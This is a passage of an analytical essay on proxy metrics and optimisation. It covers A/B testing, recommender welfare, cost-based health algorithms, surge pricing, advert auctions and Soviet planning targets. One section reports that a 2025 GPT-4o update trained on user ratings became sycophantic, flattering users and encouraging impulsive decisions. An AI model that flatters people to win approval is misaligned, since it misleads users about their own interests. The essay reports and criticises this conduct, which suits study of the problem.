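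In later tests, the chosen proxy showed significant effects 8.5 times as often as the short-run north star. It never pointed significantly in the wrong direction, and in other analyses this happened in less than 1 per cent of tests. However, "long-run" here means the last week of a 30-day test. The team also built some of the metrics it found into the recommender's models, which exposes those metrics to Goodhart's law.

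Chou proposes deciding which changes to launch using a weighted average of the proxy (clicks) and the north star (plays), with more weight on the north star in larger tests. In the Netflix data, the best weight on plays is zero for tests with fewer than about 2 million users per group, 48 per cent at 5 million, and about 90 per cent at 25 million.

This helps with a problem of relying on the proxy alone. Some changes raise clicks but do nothing for the north star, and a larger test detects the extra clicks more reliably, so the company launches more of these changes. Chou's simulation includes a proxy-only rule with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent. With the main settings, that rule would launch about 28 per cent of changes that have no effect on the north star when each group has 1,000 users, and about 45 per cent when each has 20,000.

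These methods all predict something the company wants, such as daily users, plays or revenue. Someone who opens the app every day and regrets the time spent scrolling still counts as a success when the measure is daily active users, and a perfect surrogate for that measure would only identify them as a success sooner.

### What repeated selection does to welfare

Suppose a platform tests many changes and launches the 20 per cent that raise its proxy most. If the effects on the proxy and on welfare are both normally distributed with mean zero, then

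mean welfare effect of a launch = 1.4 × correlation × standard deviation of welfare effects

The correlation is between a change's effect on the proxy and its effect on welfare. The 1.4 is the average effect of the launched changes on the proxy, in standard deviations. The table gives welfare in standard deviations, on the assumption that the effects of separate launches add up.

| Correlation | Mean effect of a launch | Share of launches that harm users | Total after 100 launches |
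| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | +0.42 | 33% | +42 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.28 | 61% | −28 |

A correlation of −0.2 is too weak to notice from a few launches, and nearly four in ten launches would still help users. But over several hundred tests, the small average loss adds up to a much worse product.

These figures leave out measurement noise. If noise doubles the variance of the measured proxy effects, the correlations shrink by a factor of √2, and the mean effects become +0.30 and −0.20. Larger tests and more sensitive proxies reduce the noise, which makes a good proxy more helpful and a bad one more harmful.

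Nobody can estimate a proxy's correlation with user welfare on a real platform from these papers, because they compare proxies with north-star metrics such as daily users, not with welfare. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.3 with daily users, daily users have a correlation of 0.5 with welfare, and the proxy is related to welfare only through daily users, then the proxy's correlation with welfare is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

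The correlation may also change sign over time. In the earlier two-hour example, adding funny videos improves welfare only until they fill half the time. A company that checked its proxy against welfare in the first year could find a positive correlation and spend the second year launching changes that make users worse off.

### What tests miss

A two-week test will miss a gradual loss of sleep or friends. A longer test might detect it, but Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, running tests longer didn't make the results more precise.

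Tests can also mislead through *interference*, when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Suppose a ride-hailing company has 80 drivers free in an hour, and two equal groups of customers each request 50 rides, so each group gets 40. The company then tests a discount on one group, whose requests rise to 70. The 80 drivers are now split among 120 requests, so the discount group gets about 47 rides and the other group about 33. The test shows a gain of 40 per cent. But if the company gives everyone the discount, 140 requests compete for the same 80 drivers, and the total stays at 80 rides.

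Small tests also miss how creators adapt when a change reaches the whole network. Tests that randomise users similarly miss advertisers' reactions, as Hohnhold and colleagues point out. The collective trap is equally hard to detect with these tests, because people in both groups still have friends on the app.

Testing whole cities or campuses reduces interference but leaves far fewer units to compare. By the sample-size formula, a test with 100 cities in each group can reliably detect only effects of at least 0.4 times the standard deviation between cities. Most product changes have much smaller effects.

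Averages can also hide harm to a small group of users. In a test with 40,000 users in each arm, a vulnerable 1 per cent is 400 people per arm. For a metric with a 50 per cent rate, the smallest effect the company could reliably detect among them is 10 percentage points, compared with 1 point for all users. The company would also need to identify these vulnerable users before it could measure the effect on them.

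### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model did well in standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy. The company relied on the evaluation and A/B test results, finished the release on 25 April and began to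 withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's A/B tests measured users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product. Ratings had also helped to train the model, so the tests partly measured whether training on approval had produced approval. Someone who is told that a bad business plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, and won't find out that the plan is bad until long after the test. The testers' unease was a better guide to users' welfare than a statistically sound experiment, and OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over such concerns even when A/B results are good.

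### Instagram's break reminder

A launch rule can also block changes that would help users. George Volichenko testified about this in federal court in Oakland in August 2026, shortly before Meta settled with nearly every state. As a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, he studied Take a Break, a feature that suggests a ten-minute pause after a long session.

At the time, users had to switch the feature on themselves. Volichenko's team found that fewer than 0.165 per cent of teenage users did so and then took the break, NDTV Profit reports. The team wanted the feature on by default but thought this was unrealistic for all teenagers, so it proposed the default only for 13-year-olds joining Instagram, according to MLex (2026). Leaders rejected even this narrower proposal. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko testified, according to *Kid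 safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026). The core metrics were how long and how often people use Meta's products.

Volichenko also described a fear of large declines in these metrics, which several levels of leadership would have had to explain to their superiors. On his account, then, a change could fail to launch because managers expected it to lower the metrics. He said his manager told him not to worry about low adoption, because the team existed partly to protect the company from lawsuits.

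Meta denied the states' allegations. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied that the company had stalled and said "most teens didn't want" the reminder, The Jerusalem Post reports. In KERA News' *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), he says that the reminders helped less than he had hoped and that he wished Instagram had fixed the problem sooner, but that they were one of many safety features. Instagram made the reminder the default for teenagers in 2024. Under cross-examination, Volichenko agreed that even the low adoption rate meant that hundreds of thousands of teenagers had adopted the reminder. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports that he also called the team's internal report on the feature's progress accurate, though he thought its goal too modest.

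The low uptake is weak evidence that teenagers didn't want reminders. According to an internal document, usage was 1.8 per cent at one point when the feature was off by default. Meta later turned it on by default, along with other restrictions, and says 97 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 have kept them. Both figures probably reflect how rarely people change a default, and users under 16 also need a parent's consent to turn the restrictions off.

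One former employee's testimony can't establish how Meta usually makes decisions. But it fits the memo about Zuckerberg and reshares, and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, gave similar evidence. In Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), Béjar says that the company chose usage and revenue over safety almost every time. Zuckerberg had written that it was "just not true" that Meta puts profit first. Fortune (2026) reports that Mosseri told another court in February that profiting at the expense of people's well-being is bad for the company in the long run. He may be right, but a manager who has to explain this quarter's numbers has little reason to act on a long-run concern.

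### Why testing is still worth doing

Without tests, companies would probably launch more harmful changes, because people are bad at predicting which ideas will work. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metrics they were meant to improve. They also cite Google's roughly 12,000 experiments in 2009, of which about one in ten led to business changes. Somebody had believed in each of these ideas enough to build it, so a company that relied on intuition would have launched many of the failures.

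Tests have also overturned intuitions that were bad for users, such as the assumption that more adverts would earn more money. Google learned that this was wrong only because it ran its experiments for long enough. By the selection formula, choosing changes by a proxy is better for users than choosing them at random if the proxy has any positive correlation with their welfare.

Companies can use the same method to look for harm directly. Zito and colleagues recommend a long-term *holdback*, a group of users who get none of the changes that a company has launched based on a proxy. They use it to check whether many small gains on the proxy have added up to a gain in the north star. A company could also survey both groups about their sleep, mood and regrets, and after a year it might find effects that hundreds of two-week tests had missed.

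## Proxies in algorithms that allocate care, work and advertising

Improving an algorithm for nearly all its users is much harder when it allocates something scarce than when it ranks a feed, because each place, driver or advertising slot given to one person is unavailable to others. The choice of objective therefore also determines whose welfare counts.

Suppose a care programme has one place left. Maria is moderately ill and would gain two years of good health from it. Joan is very ill and would gain one. An algorithm that maximises total benefit picks Maria, while one that serves the sickest picks Joan. More data about the two patients can't settle which objective is right. Many programmes avoid the question by assuming that the sickest patients also gain the most, and then look for a proxy for sickness.

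### When cost stands in for need

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments with their doctors. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients with scores above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider it.

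At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same priority, although the algorithm did not use race.

The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's treatment over the next year about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, treatment went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, treatment cost $1,801 a year less for Black patients. All the patients had insurance, but some may have lacked transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors' biases and patients' mistrust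 of the health system reduce the care that Black patients receive.

More accurate cost forecasts wouldn't have solved this problem. Suppose two patients have the same four conditions and need the same help, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't get to the appointments and costs $7,200. Even a perfect forecast of cost would rank the first patient higher.

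To measure the distortion, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real algorithm would not necessarily produce that result, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses and only replaced White patients with Black ones. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, each with a different target.

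| Target of the prediction | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three perform reasonably well on the usual measures of accuracy, yet the choice of target nearly doubles the share of Black patients. Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

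The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the target to one that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, they were working together on a fuller measure of health for a later version of the product. The 84 per cent comes from a test on past records, so it is good evidence that a better target was available, but it doesn't show that any patient has since received more care.

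A count of illnesses is still a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so some of the old bias could return through the new target. The programme also cannot help every sick patient. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* uses a simple model to argue that predicting outcomes rarely leads to the best choice of action, unless one action is decisive for everyone. For example, two pupils may have the same risk score for dropping out of school, even though one is at risk because she needs glasses and the other because he works nights.

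### Better predictions or more places

Once a programme has a sensible target, its managers can spend money on better predictions or on more places. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two. If benefits follow a normal distribution and the programme serves the people with the highest predicted benefits, then

average benefit per person in the population = αμ + γσh(α)

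Here α is the share of people who get a place, μ is the average benefit of a place and σ is its standard deviation. The correlation between predicted and actual benefit is γ, and h(α) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. The term αμ is the benefit the programme would achieve if places were assigned by lottery, and the rest is the benefit added by prediction. For a population of 10,000 with μ = 1 and σ = 2, the totals are as follows.

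| Programme | Total benefit |
| --- | --- |
| 100 places, by lottery | 100 |
| 100 places, correlation of 0.5 | 367 |
| 100 places, perfect prediction | 633 |
| 200 places, correlation of 0.5 | 684 |

A mediocre predictor is far better than a lottery, but after that, doubling the number of places does more good than making the predictions perfect. Perdomo shows that when places are very scarce, a small increase in α is worth roughly γ/α times as much as an equal increase in γ, or about 50 times as much in the example. This ratio doesn't account for cost. Raising α from 1 to 2 per cent means paying for twice as many places, while raising γ from 0.50 to 0.51 may cost very little, so Perdomo compares the ratio of the benefits with the ratio of the costs. The result assumes that the service helps most people, so it wouldn't apply to an invasive test that harms many of those who don't need it.

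The programme in that model is designed to maximise total benefit, so it would choose Maria. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study programmes that would choose Joan. They trained a model on German records to predict how long newly registered jobseekers would stay unemployed, and tested how many of the long-term unemployed, those out of work for over a year, it could identify. Their model explained 15 per cent of the variation, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. Interviewing the 10 per cent of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would reach 28 per cent of the long-term unemployed, and interviewing 25 per cent would reach 56 per cent. To reach three-quarters, an employment office would have to interview about 40 per cent of jobseekers.

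Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". Better predictions help most when an office knows almost nothing about who is in need, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and it has just enough capacity for everyone in need. Most programmes are in between, where extra capacity usually helps more. A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the people in need than the full model.

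Rough estimates can be enough to allocate a programme well because mistakes near the cut-off reduce the total benefit only slightly. If a programme picks a school that would gain 50 instead of one that would gain 51, the total falls by 1. A school that would gain 90 is easy to identify even from poor data. In *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, Casacuberta and Hardt (2026) prove that for most plausible spreads of benefits, getting within a fraction ε of the best total takes a number of observations proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For 10 groups and a loss of at most 5 per cent, their rule of thumb gives 200 observations, compared with about 4,000 under the usual calculation. Even fewer were enough in data from five real trials.

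This does not help a patient who misses a place by one point. It also applies only when the algorithm estimates the right quantity. The hospital's algorithm made systematic errors about need, and changing the precision of its cost estimates would not have corrected them.

A programme might even do without individual predictions. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, compare two ways to spend a fixed budget on pupils. One pays for individual predictions and then helps the pupils with the lowest predicted welfare. The other uses average figures to find the worst-off schools and helps everyone in them. In the simplest version of the model, helping whole schools is at least as good if

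share of budget spent on prediction ≥ ρ(1 − g(1 − b))

where ρ is the average share of pupils who are too well off to gain the full benefit, g measures how much schools differ, from 0 to 1, and b is the share of all pupils the budget could cover. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and b is 0.1. If schools differ a lot (g = 0.8), helping whole schools wins once predictions would take 8.4 per cent of the budget. If they are much alike (g = 0.2), the threshold is 24.6 per cent. The formula favours prediction, because it assumes that predictions are perfect once the programme has paid for them.

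The researchers illustrate this with household incomes in American school districts, assuming that prediction takes a fifth of the budget and that staff can skip most of the best-off pupils. Helping whole districts worked better in their examples from greater Los Angeles and New York, while individual prediction worked better in Utah, where districts are more alike. A fifth is a high estimate for a hospital that already holds its patients' records, so the case for individual prediction is stronger there. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends the model to programmes whose data are limited, including by privacy rules. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) finds that when inequality is high or the budget is large, delaying help while better data come in can do more harm than good.

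### Drivers, riders and surge pricing

A ride-hailing company allocates work as well as rides, because the driver it sends to a passenger earns the fare. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, the objective was to minimise total waiting time. A company could instead maximise completed trips or revenue, or share trips more evenly among drivers, and each objective would favour different people. If the only free driver could take either a patient on a $7 trip to a clinic or a traveller on a $45 trip to the airport, maximising revenue would leave the patient waiting.

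When requests outnumber free drivers, most companies also raise fares, a practice called *surge pricing*. Higher fares discourage some riders and attract drivers to busy areas. They also keep drivers from wasting time on long drives to reach riders. Suppose each trip takes 12 minutes after pickup. With plenty of free cars, the nearest is 3 minutes away, so a driver can complete four trips an hour. When cars are scarce, the nearest may be 12 minutes away, and the same driver completes only two and a half. For 100 drivers, that is 250 trips an hour instead of 400. A fare that turns some riders away can therefore increase the number who get a ride.

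Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber's data to model a ride-hailing market and compared surge pricing with uniform pricing, with Uber choosing the overall price level in both cases. For every $100 of gross revenue, surge pricing leaves riders $3.57 better off and drivers $0.98 worse off, and it lowers Uber's current profits by $0.50. Castillo puts the total gain at $2.15, slightly more than the sum of these figures. Riders at every income level gain. Drivers who work long hours lose the most, especially women.

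Uber has a plausible reason to give up current profit, since riders who can always find a car may use the app more in later years. The losses to drivers are harder to reconcile with the company's own research. Uber studied an outage that hid the map of surge prices from some drivers in ten cities, and found that seeing the map raised drivers' revenue on surged trips by up to 70 per cent. But drivers who saw the map could take fares from those who didn't, so drivers as a group may not have gained.

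Surge prices depend on the time and place, so two people who request the same trip from the same corner can expect the same fare. A company could instead set a fare for each person, but to do this well, it needs to know how much a particular rider would pay to save ten minutes. Buchholz, Doval and colleagues studied this trade-off between money and time on Liftago, a platform in Prague that connects riders with licensed taxi drivers. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* explains the fear behind this research, which is that a company that knew a rider would pay $20 for a trip could charge exactly that and leave the rider with no surplus.

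Charging each rider a different fare can increase total surplus while leaving riders worse off. Suppose three riders would pay $20, $14 and $8, and each trip costs $6 to provide. The most profitable single fare is $14, and two riders travel at that price. The company makes $16 and the first rider has a surplus of $6, for a total of $22. With individual fares of $20, $14 and $8, all three travel and the total rises to $24, but the company gets all of it. Real companies can't predict so precisely what each rider would pay, and a rider with a second app can refuse a bad offer, so riders would probably keep some of the surplus.

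Individually set pay works in much the same way. If a company learns that one driver will accept $9 for a trip and another wants $12, it can offer each driver only that much. An outsider could best detect this by comparing offers to different drivers for the same trip, but the company holds those records. Castillo's estimates cover neither practice, because they compare surge fares with uniform ones.

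### What an advert auction counts

An advertising slot affects the viewer, the advertiser and the platform. Ranking by bid × predicted clicks, as in the first section, counts only the platform's expected revenue. Many auctions therefore add a term for the viewer's experience:

score = bid × predicted probability of the action + quality

The action is whatever the advertiser pays for, such as a purchase. Quality is the platform's estimate of how welcome the advert is, expressed in money and based on signals such as how often people hide it.

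Suppose a woman left a pair of boots in an online shop's basket yesterday, and two advertisers each bid $10 per sale to reach her. One wants to show her the same boots again. The other, a repair shop she has never heard of, could mend her old pair.

| | Boots in her basket | Repair shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a sale if she sees the advert | 3% | 2% |
| Bid × chance | 30 cents | 20 cents |
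| Quality | 1 cent | 4 cents |
| Score | 31 cents | 24 cents |
| Chance of a sale without the advert | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Extra sales per 1,000 viewers | 2 | 19 |

The boots advert wins. Among 1,000 similar viewers, the boot shop will record 30 sales from its advert, but 28 of those buyers would have bought the boots anyway. If each extra sale leaves the buyer $15 better off, the boots advert is worth $30 to these viewers and the repair shop's is worth $285. The quality term could reverse the order only if the gap in quality were more than 10 cents, and here it is 3 cents.

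The shop is also paying up to $300 for two extra sales. It could find this out by running an A/B test that hides the advert from some shoppers, but an advertising manager whose bonus depends on recorded sales may be reluctant to run one. The formula also does not distinguish purchases people are happy with from those they regret.

### Maximising surplus directly

Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022), who all worked for the advertising company Criteo, propose a different objective for online shops in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*. They point out that clicks are free, so a click is weak evidence of whether a product is worth its price. In their model, a shopper knows about a few products and buys the one with the largest gap between willingness to pay and price, or nothing if every gap is negative. A recommendation adds a product to the ones the shopper knows about, and its value is the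 difference it makes to the shopper's decision. An advert for boots that the shopper would have bought anyway has no value.

They suggest maximising the combined surplus of buyer and seller. If the seller's gain is the price, then

(willingness to pay − price) + price = willingness to pay

The price cancels out, so the recommender favours the item the shopper would pay the most for, even when another item would leave her better off. If she would pay $100 for a $95 coat and $90 for a $50 coat, the recommender favours the first, because her surplus plus the price is $100 instead of $90. Her own surplus, however, is $5 instead of $40.

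Real shopping data doesn't show true willingness to pay, so the researchers tested the idea on simulated shoppers. These are the average results when each shopper sees one recommendation.

| Recommender | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' revenue | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows true preferences, maximises buyers' surplus | 14.32 | 6.25 | 20.58 |
| Knows true preferences, maximises the total | 11.31 | 10.19 | 21.51 |
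| Learns from past sales, maximises the total | 6.78 | 4.96 | 11.74 |
| Learns from past sales, maximises revenue | 4.37 | 7.06 | 11.43 |

If the recommender has perfect knowledge, maximizing total surplus instead of buyers' surplus raises the total by less than 5 per cent and reduces buyers' surplus by a fifth. The recommender that has to learn from sales achieves only about half the possible total. That is still more than the 7.03 achieved at best by one that ignores prices and treats each purchase like a click.

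Counting revenue as the seller's gain also leaves out the cost of making the product. A lamp worth $100 to the buyer that costs $90 to make creates $10 of surplus, while one worth $80 that costs $20 to make creates $60. The formula still ranks the first higher. Heymann and colleagues note that a shop could use profit instead, which would correct this.

### Willingness to pay is also a proxy

Prices have an advantage over clicks and predicted costs because people who have to pay consider plans and needs that no log records. But willingness to pay depends on how much money someone has as well as how much they would benefit.

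Suppose one car is available on a wet night. Dina, who earns $20,000 a year, needs it for a hospital appointment and would pay at most $15. Paul, who earns $200,000, wants to avoid a short walk and would pay $50. At a fare of $30, Paul gets the car, which maximizes total surplus in dollars. But economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, which makes a dollar worth ten times as much to Dina as to Paul. Under that assumption, Dina would have benefited three times as much from the ride as Paul did.

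The hospital's algorithm had a similar flaw. It ranked patients for places in the programme by treatment cost, which reflects the care they can get as well as the care they need, so it favoured people with better access to care.

The objection is weaker for rides. Castillo found that riders at every income level gain from surge pricing, because under a uniform fare the car would go to whoever asked at the right moment, not necessarily Dina, and there might be no car nearby at all. Fares are also small compared with most people's incomes, unlike the price of a year of medical care. A city worried about people like Dina could pay for their trips to hospital without changing fares, though a company has little reason to do this itself.

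The other difficulty is that the company chooses the price. When people complained about surge fares, Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, replied: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Jackson, in *An Algorithmic Bon Marché?*, objects that algorithms inside a few large firms set ride-hailing prices, and that the designers answer to managers and shareholders. Both are partly right, since Uber's fares respond to supply and demand according to rules that Uber writes. Castillo's estimates don't show whether those rules make fares too high on average, because Uber chooses the overall level of fares in both cases he compares.

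## How platform allocation compares with central planning

Uber's surge pricing resembles a rule that the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed for socialist planners in 1936. Lange wanted a state board to set the prices of machines and materials, raising them when it saw a shortage and lowering them when it saw a surplus. Under *central planning*, an authority allocates goods by setting targets and quantities instead of relying on market prices. Lange was defending a form of it against economists who thought it could never work. Their dispute, the socialist calculation debate, is relevant to platforms because a feed also allocates something scarce, its users' attention, from one centre.

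### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate in 1920. Kane (2017), in *Economic Flaws in Computerized Socialism*, illustrates Mises's argument with planners who could lay a railway track in steel or platinum. To choose sensibly, they need to know how much each metal's other uses are worth. In a market, the price of platinum reflects this because jewellers and chemical works also bid for the metal. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody bids and no such price exists. Mises concluded that planners would be "groping in the dark", even if everyone worked selflessly for the common good.

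Lange replied that a board could find the right prices by trial and error. People would still choose their own jobs and what to buy, and managers of state factories would treat the board's prices as fixed. Suppose the board priced steel at 100 roubles a tonne, and factories ordered 1,200 tonnes when the mills produced only 1,000. The board would raise the price until orders matched supply. By 1967 Lange thought a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" (quoted in the economics blog Conversable Economist).

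Mises's successors now concede part of this. Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, defends the Austrian side but accepts that a board can assign prices and that a computer could work out, without pricing anything, which sets of goods a stock of resources can produce.

In 1945 Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason to doubt central planning. He argued that finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if one person knew everything about resources, techniques and preferences, but that this knowledge is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. A shipping agent knows which lorry will come back half empty this afternoon, and a shopkeeper knows which spare stock could cover a gap in supply. Acemoglu (2023) quotes Hayek's view that such knowledge "cannot enter into statistics". Prices let people use it anyway. In Hayek's example, when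 tin becomes scarce its price rises, and users cut back without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

Kane goes further and argues that much of this knowledge doesn't exist until people buy, sell and compete. A shopper may not know what she would give up for a warmer coat until she sees one with a price on it, so planners couldn't have learned this from a survey beforehand.

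According to the market-anarchist website C4SS, a production problem in the plywood industry led the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich in 1939 to the method now called linear programming. It finds the plan that maximises a weighted sum of outputs with the available resources. For example, if a workshop makes chairs and tables and planners have given each a weight, the method finds how many of each to make.

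| | Machine hours | Sheets of plywood | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One chair | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One table | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Available | 100 | 70 | |

The best plan is 40 chairs and 30 tables, which scores 270. With one more machine hour, the workshop could make 39 chairs and 31 tables and score 272, so an hour is worth 2. An extra sheet of plywood is worth 1. These values are *shadow prices*, the amounts by which one more unit of each resource would improve the best plan. A stool made from one hour and two sheets uses resources worth 4, so a manager should make it only if the planners give a stool a weight above 4.

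Shadow prices let local managers make decisions without seeing the whole plan, much as Hayek said market prices do. But shadow prices depend on the planners' weights. If a chair's weight rises from 3 to 4, the best plan for chairs and tables doesn't change, but the shadow price of an hour becomes 1 and that of a sheet becomes 3, so the stool now uses resources worth 7.

### What factories did to meet their targets

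The Soviet Union ran its industry mainly by output targets, not by the kinds of prices Lange or Kantorovich proposed. Managers' bonuses and careers depended on meeting the targets. In 1983 the country had about 12 million distinct products and nearly 50,000 industrial establishments. Planners couldn't specify every size and design, so they set many targets as totals in units such as tonnes, roubles or tonne-kilometres of freight.

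The economist Alec Nove examined such targets in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958), and his later history of the Soviet economy gives examples of their effects. Steel mills made sheet too thick because their plans were in tonnes. A mill could meet a 1,000-tonne plan with half the area of sheet if it rolled the sheet 2 millimetres thick instead of 1, so orders for thin sheet put the plan at risk. Lorries made pointless journeys to add tonne-kilometres. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained in 1959 that chandeliers were too heavy because their makers had plans in tonnes, and that sofas were too large because a bigger sofa brought in more roubles.

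The most famous example is the story of a nail factory that made only tiny nails when its target was a number of nails and only huge ones when its target was a weight. The best-known version is a satirical cartoon in the Soviet humour magazine *Krokodil*, probably from 1954, which shows a factory that has met its whole plan with one gigantic nail. In 1957 *Newsweek* reported that a real factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga, had switched from small nails to large ones when its target changed, and had never made medium ones. That may be true, but *Newsweek* could have been repeating a joke already in circulation, so the steel and the chandeliers are better evidence.

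Targets also discouraged managers from producing as much as they could. Planners commonly based next year's target on this year's output, which Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls an almost universal feature of economic planning. Suppose a manager earns 1 rouble for each unit above target, and next year's target equals this year's output. Making one extra unit this year earns a rouble now and costs a rouble next year, so a manager who could make 110 units has little reason to exceed a target of 100. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, notes that the same problem arises in capitalist firms.

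Planners also received unreliable information, because factories had reasons to hide spare capacity and exaggerate results. A declassified CIA analysis found that official figures overstated growth, partly because they counted high prices for supposedly new products as extra output.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), which discusses Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, accepts that Soviet factories gamed their targets but argues that the main problem was the allocation of inputs. A good factory could fail to produce useful things because nobody had assigned it a part it needed. *Red Plenty* is fiction, though closely based on history, so this is an interpretation. If this is right, an algorithm could avoid misallocating inputs, the most damaging fault of Soviet planning, even if it shared the most famous one, gamed targets.

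### The argument that platforms repeat the failure

Someone who thinks that platforms make the planners' mistake could argue as follows.

1. Inside a platform, a central optimiser allots attention, and prices do not.
2. The optimiser steers by targets that the centre can measure.
3. Those targets leave out much of what users value.
4. The platform will therefore fail users as Soviet planning failed its citizens.

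Platform allocation and central planning use similar mathematics. Kantorovich's planners maximised a weighted sum of outputs, and X ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions. In both cases, somebody has to choose the weights, which set how much one output or action counts relative to another.

Prices do allot attention in advertising. A bakery with 200 unsold cakes at three o'clock can raise its bid for local adverts, and the platform doesn't need to know why. The auction uses the bakery's local knowledge much as Hayek said prices would. Surge fares similarly let riders and drivers act on what they know, although the company sets the fares, as the planning board would have done in Lange's proposal.

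Viewers have no such way to signal what their attention is worth. A student with an exam tomorrow can't raise the price of her time. She can close the app, but while it is open, the algorithm may treat an hour of her time the same as it did during the holidays. The platform also decides how many advertising slots to insert, and viewers don't bid against advertisers for them. So the claim is largely true of ordinary posts, partly true of adverts, and mostly false of rides.

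Even so, organisations often allocate resources without prices. Newspaper editors choose front-page stories without auctioning the space to reporters, and supermarket managers arrange their shelves without running an internal market for the space. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) cites a thought experiment by the economist Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars sees organisations in green and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the picture is green even in capitalist countries, because most people work inside organisations where managers give instructions. Central control without prices can't be enough to cause Soviet-style failure, or almost every large company would have failed.

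### What a feed measures better than a ministry

Like Soviet planners, platforms steer by targets they can measure, but they measure in far more detail than the planners could. A target of 1,000 tonnes of sheet steel leaves out the thickness each customer needs. A recommender makes a separate prediction for each user and post, so it avoids much of the loss that came from lumping different products into one total.

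A platform's data are also more reliable than a central planner's in one respect. Factory managers had a reason to exaggerate their output because planners judged them on the figures they reported, whereas a viewer who watches a video for 40 seconds isn't trying to meet a quota. Creators are more like the factory managers, since they can raise their comment counts by asking for comments, without making better posts.

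More detailed data doesn't make up for what a target omits. A steel mill could report the thickness of every sheet correctly and still have no incentive to prevent rust. A platform can predict each person's viewing time to the second without learning whether they will regret it. The same problem arises in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a teacher paid by test scores, even though the scores are reported accurately.

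Hayek's argument applies to feeds in a modified form. A recommender can often infer people's tastes from their behaviour, and much of what it lacks is knowledge of what they are trying to do with their day. Its recommendations can also reveal interests that people couldn't have reported. Someone who has never heard of Georgian choral music can't ask for it, but may develop a lifelong interest after a feed recommends one song. Kane's point that preferences emerge through choices is a reason to let algorithms experiment and to doubt planners who rely on surveys.

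### Leaving the platform and running experiments

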